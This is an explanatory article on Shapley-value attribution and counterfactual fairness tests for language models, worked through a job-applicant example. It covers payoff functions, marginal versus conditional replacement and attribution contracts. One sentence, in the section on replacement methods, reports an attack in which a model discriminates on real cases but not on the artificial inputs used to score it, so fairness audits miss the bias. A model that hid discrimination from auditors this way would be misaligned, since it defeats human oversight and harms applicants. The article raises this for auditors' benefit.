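# Shapley-value attribution and counterfactual fairness tests for large generative models

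## What do attribution and counterfactual tests ask of a model?

Shapley-value attribution and counterfactual fairness testing are two ways of studying a trained AI model by changing its input and recording how its output changes. Attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. A counterfactual fairness test changes a person's apparent group, such as their race or gender, and checks whether the output changes too. Both are post-hoc methods, which researchers apply to a finished model without changing it. Researchers developed both around models that return a single number or label, such as a predicted grade. Large language models return paragraphs, so applying either method to them requires several choices that the original designs did not.

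Suppose an employer gives a language model three facts about a job applicant: the name Emma Clarke, "five years' experience" and "led a team". The model writes a short assessment that recommends an interview. The employer can use attribution to ask how much each fact contributed to the assessment, and a counterfactual test to ask whether the assessment would have changed if the applicant's name had been James Clarke.

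### From prompt to text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Mindful Modeler's blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which splits into eight tokens, including four for "Krusty Krab": "Kr", "usty", "Kr" and "ab". The split depends on the model. Anthropic changed its splitting rules with Claude Opus 4.7, and the same text can now take up to 35% more tokens. Anyone running an attribution study therefore has to decide which parts of the prompt receive scores. A part may be a single token, but in the job example the natural parts are the name and the two phrases.

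The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. GPT-5's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens. For the Krusty Krab question, the most probable next token was "No", at about 36%. The question comes from a cartoon, where the reply also begins with "No". Software usually reports the natural logarithm of the probability, which here is −1.018. A log-probability of zero means the token is certain, and lower values mean it is less likely.

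The model selects one token, adds it to the text and computes a new set of probabilities, and so on until it selects a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Such products become minute for long answers, so researchers add logarithms instead. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of −1.02. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, a framework for attributing generated text, divide the sum by the number of tokens. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $\ell$ tokens, their measure is

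$$\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The three-token answer scores −0.34. The division keeps a long answer from scoring low merely because it is long.

This measure does not require the model to generate new text. A researcher can keep Emma Clarke's assessment word for word, delete "led a team" from the prompt, and compute the probability the model now assigns to that assessment.

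When a model writes, it usually samples each token at random according to its probability, so a token with a probability of 36% comes up in about 36 of 100 draws. A setting called temperature, $T$, changes the probabilities before the draw by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. If "recommend" and "hesitate" are the only candidates, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 69% and 31%. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the more likely word approaches 100%.

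A model's answers to the same prompt can vary from one run to the next. This variation is sampling noise, and an auditor has to measure it because there may be no way to switch it off. In principle, a temperature of zero should make a model repeat itself exactly, but Anthropic warned users of earlier Claude models that results would not be fully deterministic even at 0.0, and models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward reject any temperature other than the default.

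### How much an outsider can see

Monteiro Paes and colleagues distinguish two levels of access. With full access, the researcher sees the model's scores for every token in the vocabulary at every position of the output. With text-only access, the researcher sends a prompt and sees only the answer. Some services have offered a level in between. For example, Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* announced an interface that returned the probability of each chosen token and of its top alternatives.

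Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers has full access, but commercial models have been moving towards returning only text. According to Mindful Modeler, GPT-5 and Claude return no log-probabilities at all. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* allowed them only if the user turned off the reasoning the model generates before its answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* sets the same condition, but GPT-6 Astra, the top model in that range, has no setting that turns reasoning off. The evidence on Google's newer models is thinner. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's forum, the developer J_Kvt reported that two of Google's interfaces no longer returned log-probabilities for them, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Researchers can therefore compute the log-probability of a fixed answer on open-weight models, but auditors of the strongest commercial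 systems mostly have to collect answers and compare their wording.

An auditor can run both attribution and counterfactual tests with text-only access to a model. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, requires the model's weights, which outside auditors of a commercial model do not have. The blog Mindful Modeler argues that, despite some early promise, mechanistic interpretability has failed to deliver for people who use language models. This is one blogger's view of a young field, and the case for input-based tests does not depend on it. The two approaches also answer different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, defines interpretability as a property of a model, the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure. Attribution is narrower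 because it divides a single prediction among the parts of a single input.

Asking the model why it recommended Emma Clarke would be easier, but its reply is also generated text. If the reply credits her experience, the employer can check this only by running an input-based test, which means changing the experience and seeing what happens to the assessment. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such explanations unstable and highly variable in quality. An auditor also cannot count on being able to read the reasoning that precedes an answer. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a model that always reasons first but returns empty reasoning text by default. The model may refuse requests that push it to reproduce that reasoning in its reply.

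### Removing a part and replacing a part

To measure how much each part of a prompt contributes to the output, the researcher keeps a subset of the parts, called a coalition, removes the rest and records the output. A prompt with three parts has eight coalitions, from the empty prompt to the full one. The simplest score, leave-one-out, compares the output for the full prompt with the output when one part is missing. The Shapley value uses all eight coalitions and averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Whatever replaces a removed part, even if it is only a gap, is called the baseline.

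In a counterfactual test, the researcher keeps the experience and team the same and changes only the cue, the part of the prompt that signals group membership. Here the cue is the first name, so the prompts about Emma and James Clarke form a counterfactual pair.

Both methods intervene on the input. Attribution compares the prompt with versions that have information removed, while a counterfactual test compares it with an equally full prompt about someone else. The results can disagree. If a model writes warmer assessments whenever a prompt names the applicant, whoever that is, the name will get a high attribution score, but swapping Emma for James will change nothing. Another model might write the same assessment for a nameless applicant as for Emma, but a more generous one for James. Deleting Emma's name then has no effect, so it can score zero, even though swapping it for James changes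 the assessment. A low attribution score for the name therefore doesn't prove that the model treats applicants equally.

Removing part of the input and substituting something else become the same operation when the baseline is a substitute of the same kind. Mindful Modeler cites a tutorial for Captum, a software library for attribution, that replaces place names in a sentence with other place names. The sentence stays plausible, but the score now measures the effect of this place compared with other places, whereas deletion would measure the effect of mentioning a place at all.

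Both methods took their present form in 2017. Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in game theory in 1953. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used it to unify six existing explanation methods in a framework they named SHAP. They tested SHAP on decision trees and on a network that classifies images of handwritten digits, where they used the scores to choose which pixels to erase so that the network would classify an 8 as a 3. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) called a decision fair to an individual if it would be the same in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. They tested this on predictions of first-year law-school grades, using data on 21,790 students from 163 schools. They compared the distributions of predicted grades before and after a simulated change of the students'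 race or sex, which should match if the predictor is fair.

That definition covers more than a change of name. A person who had lived as a member of another group might also have had different schooling or a different career, but swapping the name leaves the rest of the application unchanged. Kusner and colleagues discuss experiments that randomise the names on job applications and treat them as interventions on one aspect of race, how others perceive it. An employer who replaces Emma with James learns how the model responds to a name, but not how a man's record would have come to differ from hers.

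### When the output is prose

A language model fits the 2017 framework well in one respect. Mindful Modeler calls it a classifier, since at each step it assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible next tokens. A researcher can pick one of them, such as "No", and compute how much each part of the prompt raised or lowered its log-probability. Longer outputs are harder to explain this way because each output token gets its own set of scores. A six-token reply to an eight-token question yields 48 scores. A 200-token assessment written from three facts, each scored as a unit, would yield 600, and the employer would still have no single score for the recommendation.

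Attribution needs a single number to divide. Sarpong and Commey define a model accordingly, as a function that takes an input and returns a real number. A written assessment is not a number, so somebody must choose a rule, called the payoff function, that turns it into one. The payoff might be the log-probability of the original assessment, or it might be 1 if the last sentence recommends an interview and 0 if not. The phrase "led a team" could score highly under the first rule because the assessment repeats it, but score zero under the second because the assessment would have recommended an interview anyway.

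Researchers with text-only access often measure how closely a new answer resembles the original. One measure is embedding similarity, for which a separate model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, and it reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. Another option is a judge model, a language model that rates an answer or compares two answers according to written instructions, for example by grading how favourable an assessment is from 1 to 10. It can grade the quality that the employer cares about, but its own errors and sampling noise affect the grades.

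Sampling noise also makes any comparison based on one answer per prompt unreliable. Emma's assessment might suggest inviting her to interview on one run and telephoning her first on the next. If James's assessment then suggests an interview, the name may have had nothing to do with it. The auditor has to run each prompt many times and check whether the answers differ more between the names than within each name. Attribution has the same problem, since the change after deleting "led a team" combines the effect of the deletion with random variation between runs.

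Even a difference that persists over many runs may be harmless. Assessments of James will use "he" where those of Emma use "she", and a test that counted every change of wording would treat this as unequal treatment. A tiny difference can also be decisive, since adding "not" before "recommend" reverses the verdict but leaves the text almost unchanged. Equal output is a workable standard for a predicted grade. For prose, requiring identical wording is too strict, and requiring only a general resemblance is too lax about substance. Some researchers avoid the problem with a forced-choice test, in which the model must pick an option, answer yes or no, or give a number. This makes the output similar to that of a 2017 classifier. But the employer in the example reads the whole assessment, and may still reject an applicant because of a lukewarm paragraph before a "yes".

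## How does the Shapley value divide credit among the parts of an input?

To attribute Emma Clarke's assessment to the facts in the prompt, the employer first needs a payoff for every coalition of those facts. Suppose the payoff is the probability that the assessment recommends an interview, estimated from many runs of each prompt. With none of the three facts, the probability is 0.20. "Five years' experience" alone raises it to 0.50, and "led a team" alone raises it to 0.40. With both phrases, it is 0.60. Adding the name to any of these prompts does not change the probability, so these four probabilities cover all eight coalitions.

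Separately, the two phrases add 0.30 and 0.20 to the starting probability, but together they add only 0.40. The shortfall of 0.10 is an interaction, since each phrase partly substitutes for the other. Any method that gives each phrase a single score needs a rule for dividing this shortfall between them.

### Averaging over every order

Shapley studied games in which players cooperate to earn a joint payoff. He imagined the players joining one at a time in random order, and credited each with the average amount the payoff rises when they join. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) called this a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". One of his examples has a landlord with a cornfield and peasants who own only their labour. Suppose one peasant could harvest six sacks from the field and two could harvest nine. The landlord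 adds nothing if he arrives first, six sacks if he arrives second and nine if he arrives last. His share is the average, five sacks, and the two peasants split the other four.

For $n$ parts, the Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all parts, $S$ is a coalition without part $i$, $|S|$ is the number of parts in it, and $v$ is the payoff function. The bracket holds the part's marginal contribution, the change in payoff when it joins $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. Of the $n!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ meet this condition, because the parts before $i$ can come in any sequence and so can the parts after it.

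The job example has six orders:

| Order of joining | Name adds | Experience adds | Leadership adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, experience, leadership | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Name, leadership, experience | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Experience, name, leadership | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Experience, leadership, name | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Leadership, name, experience | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Leadership, experience, name | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
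| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The scores sum to 0.40, the difference between the full prompt's 0.60 and the empty prompt's 0.20. Together, the two phrases add 0.10 less than the sum of what each adds on its own. The Shapley value splits this shortfall equally, so each phrase scores 0.05 less than it adds on its own.

Leave-one-out uses only the last step of each order. Deleting the experience from the full prompt lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.40, for a score of 0.20. Deleting the leadership lowers it to 0.50, for a score of 0.10. These scores sum to 0.30, leaving 0.10 of the increase unassigned. The sum can also be too high. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025), a study of Shapley attribution for language models, gives the example of two parts that produce a payoff of 1 together and nothing otherwise. Leave-one-out gives each part a score of 1, so the scores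 sum to twice the payoff.

If the employer only wants to know what would happen if Emma left out her experience, leave-one-out is still the right tool. It gives the correct fall of 0.20, while the Shapley value of 0.25 would overstate it.

### Four axioms and a single solution

Shapley proved that only one formula satisfies a certain set of axioms. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Shapley value*, by Sobolev, lists the three axioms from 1953 as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. The efficiency axiom also covered players who contribute nothing, but later authors usually cover them in a separate fourth axiom.

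Efficiency requires the scores to sum to the full payoff. In game theory an empty coalition has a payoff of zero, but a language model responds even to an empty prompt. Naudot and colleagues therefore use that response as the baseline, as the job example does with its 0.20. The equality can fail if the model generates a new random answer each time the calculation uses the same coalition. Symmetry requires equal scores for two parts that add the same amount to every coalition, even if one is a single word and the other a long sentence. The null-player axiom, also called the dummy axiom, requires a score of zero for a part that never changes the payoff, such as Emma's name.

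Linearity requires that when payoffs are added, subtracted or averaged, a part's scores combine in the same way. If two judge models grade the assessment, a part's score for the average grade must equal the average of its scores for the two grades. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026), a study of financial text, uses the axiom to explain why a model favours one category over another. A word's score for the gap between two category probabilities is its score for the first minus its score for the second.

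Sarpong and Commey outline the proof of uniqueness, which breaks a payoff function into a sum of simple games. In each game, the payoff is a fixed amount if every member of a particular group of parts is present and zero otherwise. The null-player axiom gives parts outside the group zero, while symmetry and efficiency force an equal split among the members. By linearity, each part's total credit is the sum of its shares across the games. The job example breaks into 0.30 for experience, 0.20 for leadership and −0.10 for the pair. Splitting the −0.10 equally gives experience 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 and leadership 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, as before.

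Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), describe a rule that becomes possible without linearity. It gives null players nothing and divides the credit equally among the others. Both phrases would then score 0.20, even though experience adds more than leadership at every stage. Linearity excludes this unhelpful result, but it is also the hardest axiom to justify. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. Users who want only a ranking may not need efficiency, which fixes the total of the scores. *WeightedSHAP*, a 2022 paper on alternative weightings, points out that multiplying every score by the same constant leaves their order unchanged.

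### SHAP and KernelSHAP

Researchers had used Shapley values to explain individual predictions before 2017. Lundberg and Lee added a common form for many explanation methods and a proof that singled out the Shapley value among them. They treated an explanation as a small model in its own right:

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. In the job example, $\phi_0$ is 0.20 and the other coefficients are 0.25, 0.15 and 0. The six methods that SHAP unified all produce explanations of this form and differ in how they choose the coefficients. One of them is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour around one input.

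Lundberg and Lee require three properties of the coefficients. Under local accuracy, the coefficients must add up to the model's output for the given input. Under missingness, an absent part must have a coefficient of zero. Under consistency, if a part contributes at least as much to every coalition in a second model as in the first, its coefficient must not be lower in the second. Once a researcher has fixed how to handle absent parts, only the Shapley values have all three properties.

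The proof also led to a new way of computing the scores. KernelSHAP runs the model on various coalitions and fits the equation for $g$ by linear regression, giving each coalition $S$ the weight

$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

The binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of size $|S|$. LIME's designers chose their weights by rule of thumb, whereas Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the regression return the Shapley values. The formula gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so the fitted equation has to match the values of both exactly. With ten parts, a coalition of one or nine parts has a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014.

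In the job example, the other six coalitions have equal weight. The fitted equation predicts 0.45 for experience alone and 0.35 for leadership alone, but the true figures are 0.50 and 0.40. No equation of this form can match all the payoffs, because the phrases interact and the equation has no interaction term. An employer who sees only the scores cannot tell that the phrases overlap.

KernelSHAP estimates every score from the same set of model runs, and it can work with a sample of the coalitions. In Lundberg and Lee's tests, it needed fewer runs than earlier sampling methods for similar accuracy. Many other estimators followed. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) compare 24 algorithms and separate the choice of how to remove information about a part from the choice of how to estimate the scores. KernelSHAP's regression deals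 only with estimation. The choice of how to remove information can change the scores even when they are computed exactly.

### True to the model or true to the data

The job example simply deletes absent phrases, but a model that predicts from a table usually needs a value in every column. Researchers fill the gaps with values from a dataset and average the model's outputs. Marginal replacement draws these values without regard to what is already known about the person. Conditional replacement draws values that are likely given what is known. To hide the weight of someone two metres tall, the marginal method picks weights from the whole population, and the conditional method picks them from other very tall people. In symbols, the two payoff functions are

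$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_S$ holds the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the random replacements. Some authors call the first version interventional and the second observational.

If the inputs are independent of one another, the two versions agree. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how far apart they can be otherwise. Their model has two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data the two always match. The model returns the first input and ignores the second. For a case where both inputs are 1, the payoffs and scores are:

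| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff, neither input known | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Payoff, only the first known | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff, only the second known | 1/2 | 1 |
| Payoff, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the first input | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Score of the second input | 0 | 1/4 |

Under conditional replacement, the ignored input gets half the credit because anyone who knows it can infer the other. Janzing and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the null-player axiom, even though the model ignores that input, because the axioms apply to the payoff function and not directly to the model. Learning the ignored input changes the conditional payoff, so it is not a null player. They favour marginal replacement on causal grounds, since changing one input to a program leaves the others as they were. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional replacement and used the marginal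 version as an easier approximation, but Janzing and colleagues consider that definition mistaken and the marginal version correct.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional replacement depends on what the user wants to learn. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using data on 25,535 people. Body mass index, which was not an input, received zero credit with marginal replacement but some credit with conditional replacement, because it correlates with inputs the model does use.

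Two further experiments support their view. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and reset up to ten of each applicant's characteristics to the average, starting with the highest-scoring. Predicted risk fell much further with marginal scores than with conditional ones, because changing a characteristic that the model ignores cannot help. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to select one gene from each correlated group. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40. A bank's customer needs to know about the bank's model, whereas a biologist wants to know about the disease and may not care which of several equally good models produced the ranking. But marginal scores also spread credit among correlated genes if the model itself does, so the biologist could use them with such a model.

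Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) warn in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that a fairness auditor could see a large conditional score for a forbidden characteristic and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. In their diabetes model, seven of the ten variables had no effect on the prediction, yet all seven received conditional credit. Chen, Janizek and colleagues consider this behaviour useful because it can reveal permitted inputs that stand in for a protected attribute. Both points hold, because a conditional score for race can be evidence of a stand-in without being evidence that the model would respond to a change in the race field alone. Checking the correlations directly, which the same paper mentions as an alternative, would identify stand-ins with less risk of confusion.

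Both versions have technical problems. Marginal replacement runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a first input of 1 with a second of 0 in the example above. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this, in which a model discriminates on real cases but not on the artificial ones, so its scores hide the discrimination. Conditional replacement requires estimates of how all the inputs vary together, and its scores depend on which inputs the researcher includes. If a third input always matched the other two, each would score 1/6, and the only input that the model uses would lose a third of its credit.

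*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another approach, which uses knowledge of which inputs cause which others and separates an input's direct effect from its effect through other inputs. The field has not settled on one method. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) finds that no existing replacement rule applies more broadly than the rest. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes both versions for the same fairness audit.

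### From fair shares to explanations

Shapley's theory assumes that players value the payoff on a common scale and can transfer it freely, as the landlord and the peasants can with the corn. The phrases in a prompt have no claim to a share of a probability, so fairness among them is no reason to adopt the axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi instead regard efficiency as part of the question, since the user asked for the whole difference to be divided. They defend linearity by arguing that attribution forces the model into an additive form, so it should preserve any additive structure the model already has.

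Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values work well for additive models but doubt their use elsewhere. In a model that multiplies two independent inputs, each with an average of zero, inputs of 1 and 10 give an output of 10, and each input scores 5. Inputs of 2 and 5 would get the same scores. An equal split is defensible, because neither input alone changes the average output, but it doesn't show how the output would respond to a change in either one.

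Their other objection is that Shapley values may not give people the explanation they want. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, but Shapley values have a built-in comparison, which in the job example is with a prompt containing no facts about the applicant. An employer may be more interested in why Emma did better than another candidate. The scores also don't show what to change. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that returns $2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with $x=1$ gets the highest possible output, 2, and since the average output is 0, $x$ gets a score of +2. A positive score might encourage that person to increase $x$, which would lower the output.

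*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs cases in which exact Shapley values are zero for inputs that the paper defines as relevant to a prediction and nonzero for inputs it defines as irrelevant. These cases show that the scores can mislead, but not how often they do in practice.

Defenders of the Shapley value respond by narrowing the uniqueness claim. Sundararajan and Najmi agree that the uniqueness result means little while researchers can choose among so many payoff functions. They propose Baseline Shapley, which replaces absent parts of an input with the values from one fixed comparison input. A part that the model ignores then always receives zero credit, and they prove a uniqueness result for this version. Chen and Guo apply it to FinBERT, a language model that rates the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1. A statement that a company "reported strong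 earnings for this quarter" scores about 0.94, and a neutral comparison sentence scores about −0.04. Of the difference of about 0.98, "strong" receives 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02.

Chen and Guo also prove that if replacing the comparison word with the actual one does not lower the model's output in any context, the actual word cannot receive a negative score. They argue that a method that behaves correctly when the right answer is clear deserves more trust when it is not. This test is reasonable to require, but passing it is weak evidence for a method because leave-one-out would pass too. Sarpong and Commey argue more modestly that the axioms turn a dispute over which explanation is correct into an explicit choice of assumptions that a researcher can report. Any such choice means giving up some desirable properties, because theorems show that no attribution method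 can have them all.

The evidence on whether the scores help people is mixed. Lundberg and Lee reported user studies in which SHAP agreed with human intuition better than rival methods did. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. They also cite a 2020 study in which many data scientists misunderstood the scores but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for use. When an input has only a few parts, an employer can reduce the risk of misreading the scores by also looking at the payoffs. In the job example, the four probabilities show that experience alone raises the chance of a recommendation to 0.50 and that leadership then adds only 0.10. Neither figure can be worked out from the scores of 0.25 and 0.15.

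## What is being explained when the output is text that varies from run to run?

In the job example, the number to be divided was the probability that the assessment recommends an interview. That payoff works when the text leads to a decision, but summaries and explanations often don't lead to one. For these, researchers usually measure how well each coalition of parts preserves the original answer.

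### Turning an answer into a number

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several payoffs of this kind in their framework, MExGen. When they had full access to the model, they used the average log-probability of the original answer. This required probabilities for the whole vocabulary, because deleting an important part of the input can make a word in the original answer too unlikely to appear in any list of top alternatives.

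With text-only access, the model has to write a new answer for each coalition, and the payoff is how closely that answer resembles the original. Embedding similarity tolerates rewording, but it can stay high when an added "not" reverses the recommendation. BERTScore matches the tokens of the two answers using embeddings from a language model, which depend on the surrounding words. It can miss the reversal too, because most tokens still have a close match after "not" is added.

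BARTScore gives a second language model the new answer and computes the average log-probability that this model assigns to the original answer as a continuation. If the new answer omits a detail from the original, the score falls by an amount that depends on how easily the second model can predict the missing detail.

The entailment payoff comes from a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. A good classifier should detect a negation, but the basic version tests only whether the new answer follows from the original. "Emma Clarke has five years' experience" follows from a full assessment that includes that fact, so it could score well even though it omits the recommendation. Testing the other direction as well, which MExGen allows, would expose the omission.

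Log-probability has a different weakness, because it measures support for one exact wording. If deleting a phrase makes the model express the same recommendation in other words, the payoff can fall. Similarity measures reduce this problem but don't remove it. In one of the MExGen paper's illustrations, a model answers a question about where Beyoncé was born. Deleting two words from the source text changes the answer from "She was born and raised in Houston" to "She was born in Houston", and the payoff drops from 1.0 to 0.4 even though both answers are equally correct.

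To see how much the choice of payoff matters, Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed scores under each one for two small models. DistilBART summarised news articles, and Flan-T5-Large answered questions about short passages. The table shows how closely the ranking of the parts under each text-only payoff matched the ranking under log-probability. A Spearman rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

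| Text-only payoff | Correlation with log-probability, summaries | Correlation with log-probability, questions |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Entailment | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| BARTScore | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The text-only payoffs agreed much better with one another, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.91. Embedding similarity and BERTScore agreed most closely in both tasks, so an auditor who runs one gains little by adding the other.

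A further test on 1,000 articles deleted the highest-scoring parts, up to 20% of the text, and recorded how far each payoff fell. Each ranking generally did best on the payoff used to produce it. Log-probability rankings also did well on the other payoffs, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability where it is available. Among the payoffs that can be used without it, BERTScore came closest to log-probability.

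In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company, 57% thought attribution scores based on BERTScore better explained how the model had produced a summary, while 35% chose those based on log-probability. When asked which they liked more, 64% chose BERTScore and 31% chose log-probability. The participants saw highlighted articles and their summaries, but not how the model behaved on altered prompts. They may have preferred highlights that resembled the summary, so the survey is better evidence of what people find convincing than of what the model relied on.

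### One translation, three maps

The gap between log-probability and the text-only payoffs need not mean that either is wrong. Log-probability measures how strongly a prompt supports an answer that already exists, whereas the text-only payoffs measure how the answer changes when the model writes it again. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that researchers often leave such differences unstated. An attribution contract states five things:

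- the score, which is the number to be divided, such as a log-probability
- what stays fixed while the method varies the rest of the input
- the target, which may be one token, a passage or the whole answer
- the generation process, such as writing from left to right or, in a diffusion model, gradually refining a whole text
- the parts eligible to receive credit.

Nguyen's example is a model that receives the instruction to translate "The dog is black." into French and writes "Le chien est noir." When the model reaches "noir", its input consists of the instruction and the three French words it has already written. One attribution method can then produce three different maps:

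| Question | Target | Stays fixed | Eligible parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict the next word? | "noir" | nothing | the prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Which words of the prompt explain this word, given the words before it? | "noir" | "Le chien est" | the prompt |
| Which words of the prompt explain the translation? | the whole sentence | the whole sentence | the prompt |

In the first map, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words make a French adjective likely. The second map holds those words fixed, and the credit moves to "black". They remain in the model's input, but the method no longer varies or scores them. The third map covers all four French words and again gives credit only to the prompt.

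Holding earlier words fixed also hides some of the prompt's influence. The instruction to write French strongly influences the choice of "noir", but "Le chien est" already shows that the sentence is in French. The word "French" may therefore get little credit for "noir", though it can still get credit in the map of the whole sentence, where it helps to explain "Le".

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of reading the first kind of map as an explanation of the prompt's influence. Suppose a model's summary of a document contains a false statement. A developer runs an attribution on the false word and finds most of the credit on the preceding words of the summary and little on the document. The map shows only that the preceding words helped to predict the false one. A passage in the document may have led the model to write those preceding words, so the document could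 still have contributed to the error. To find such a passage, the developer has to make only the document eligible for credit. The choice affects the repair, since one map directs attention to how the model generates text and the other to a passage in the source.

Two attribution tools can also give different results, with neither at fault, because their contracts differ. According to Nguyen, the software libraries Captum and Inseq typically explain one next token and let earlier output receive credit. ContextCite, another attribution method, explains the whole answer and gives credit only to the source material. Nguyen does not say which contract to choose, because that depends on the purpose. For the employer, the natural choice is to explain the assessment, or its recommendation, in terms of the facts about Emma Clarke.

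### How much the contract changes the scores

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open-weight language model, using 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset. The model wrote answers of up to 16 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token rather than sampling at random.

The attribution method was Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the model's internals. It starts from a baseline, here an input in which the numbers representing every token are zero, and moves in a straight line to the real input. Along the way it adds up the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes:

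$$A_i=(x_i-x_{0,i})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x_0+\alpha(x-x_0)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $x$ is the real input, $x_0$ is the baseline and $f$ is the score to be explained. For a smooth function, the attributions sum to $f(x)-f(x_0)$, much as Shapley values sum to the full change in payoff. On OLMoE the sum was only approximate.

When every input token could receive attribution, the model's earlier output tokens received an average of 29% of the total in absolute value. The question received 25%, the standing instructions in the system prompt 10%, and the markers that structure the chat 36%. Much of the markers' share went to the one at the start of the text, which tends to receive attribution despite having no content. A reader who used the map to explain how the prompt produced the answer would find more attribution on the answer itself than on the question.

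Discarding the scores of the earlier tokens does not solve the problem. When Nguyen held those tokens fixed and ran the method again, the new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one, and nearly half of the top five changed.

The score matters just as much, even when the target is the same token. A language model first computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and then converts the logits into probabilities:

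$$\log p_k=z_k-\log\sum_j e^{z_j},$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$. If a word in the prompt raises every logit by the same amount, it raises the chosen token's logit but leaves the token's probability unchanged. Nguyen compared the rankings of prompt tokens under three scores and found correlations of 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability.

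Probability and log-probability always rank possible outputs the same way, but they can rank the inputs' Shapley values differently. Suppose a prompt has parts A, B and C. The target token has a probability of 2% with A alone, 1% with B alone, 50% with A and C, and 60% with B and C. If the payoff is the probability, B's Shapley value is 0.045 higher than A's, because the 10-point gap with C is larger than the 1-point gap without it. If the payoff is the log-probability, A's value is about 0.26 higher, because doubling a probability from 1% to 2% raises its logarithm more than going from 50% to 60% does.

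Nguyen's percentages come from short factual answers, one attribution method and one model, so they may not hold for long assessments. Even for those, an auditor who reports that experience was "the most important part" still has to name the score being explained, whether that is a logit, a probability or a log-probability.

### Sampling each coalition afresh

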